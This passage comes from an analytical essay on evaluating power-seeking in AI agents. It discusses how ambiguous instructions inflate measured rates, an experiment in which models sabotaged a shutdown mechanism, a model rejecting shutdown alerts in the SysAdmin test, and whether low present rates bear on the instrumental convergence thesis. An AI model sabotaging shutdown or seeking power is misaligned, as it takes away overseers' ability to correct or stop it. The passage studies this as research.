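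Ambiguous instructions can make measured rates of power-seeking too high. In one well-known experiment, models often sabotaged a shutdown mechanism while solving simple maths problems, but a later analysis found that unclear instructions explained much of this. In *SysAdmin*, agents received a security alert with a code, telling them to abandon their work, and Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70% of these alerts. These refusals may reflect caution rather than resistance to human control, because the alert arrived as an ordinary user's message and the model argued that an impostor had copied the code. Azarm and colleagues sensibly left them out of their power-seeking scores.

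A defender of the thesis can also object that it is about different agents. Carlsmith had more capable systems in mind, and Tarsney's result is most informative about agents with nearly absolute power within reach, whereas the agents in *Instrumental Choices* could get only 500 credits. If power-seeking depends on what an agent stands to gain, a rate of 2% in an office job is compatible with a much higher rate when the agent could gain more.

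Someone can therefore be pleased with present models and still expect trouble. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (2025) considers most current language models fairly well aligned but is very worried about future ones.

If, as this objection holds, low rates in present systems don't count against the thesis, then high rates don't count for it without some reason to think they will carry over. The effects of usefulness and training are better candidates for carrying over than the rates themselves, because researchers can check whether these effects grow or shrink as jobs become longer and the stakes higher. The jobs in *SysAdmin* ended after 25 steps at most, which Azarm and colleagues suspect is too short for instrumental convergence to emerge. They propose tests lasting days or weeks, to give an agent time to build up control over its surroundings and find a use for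 it.
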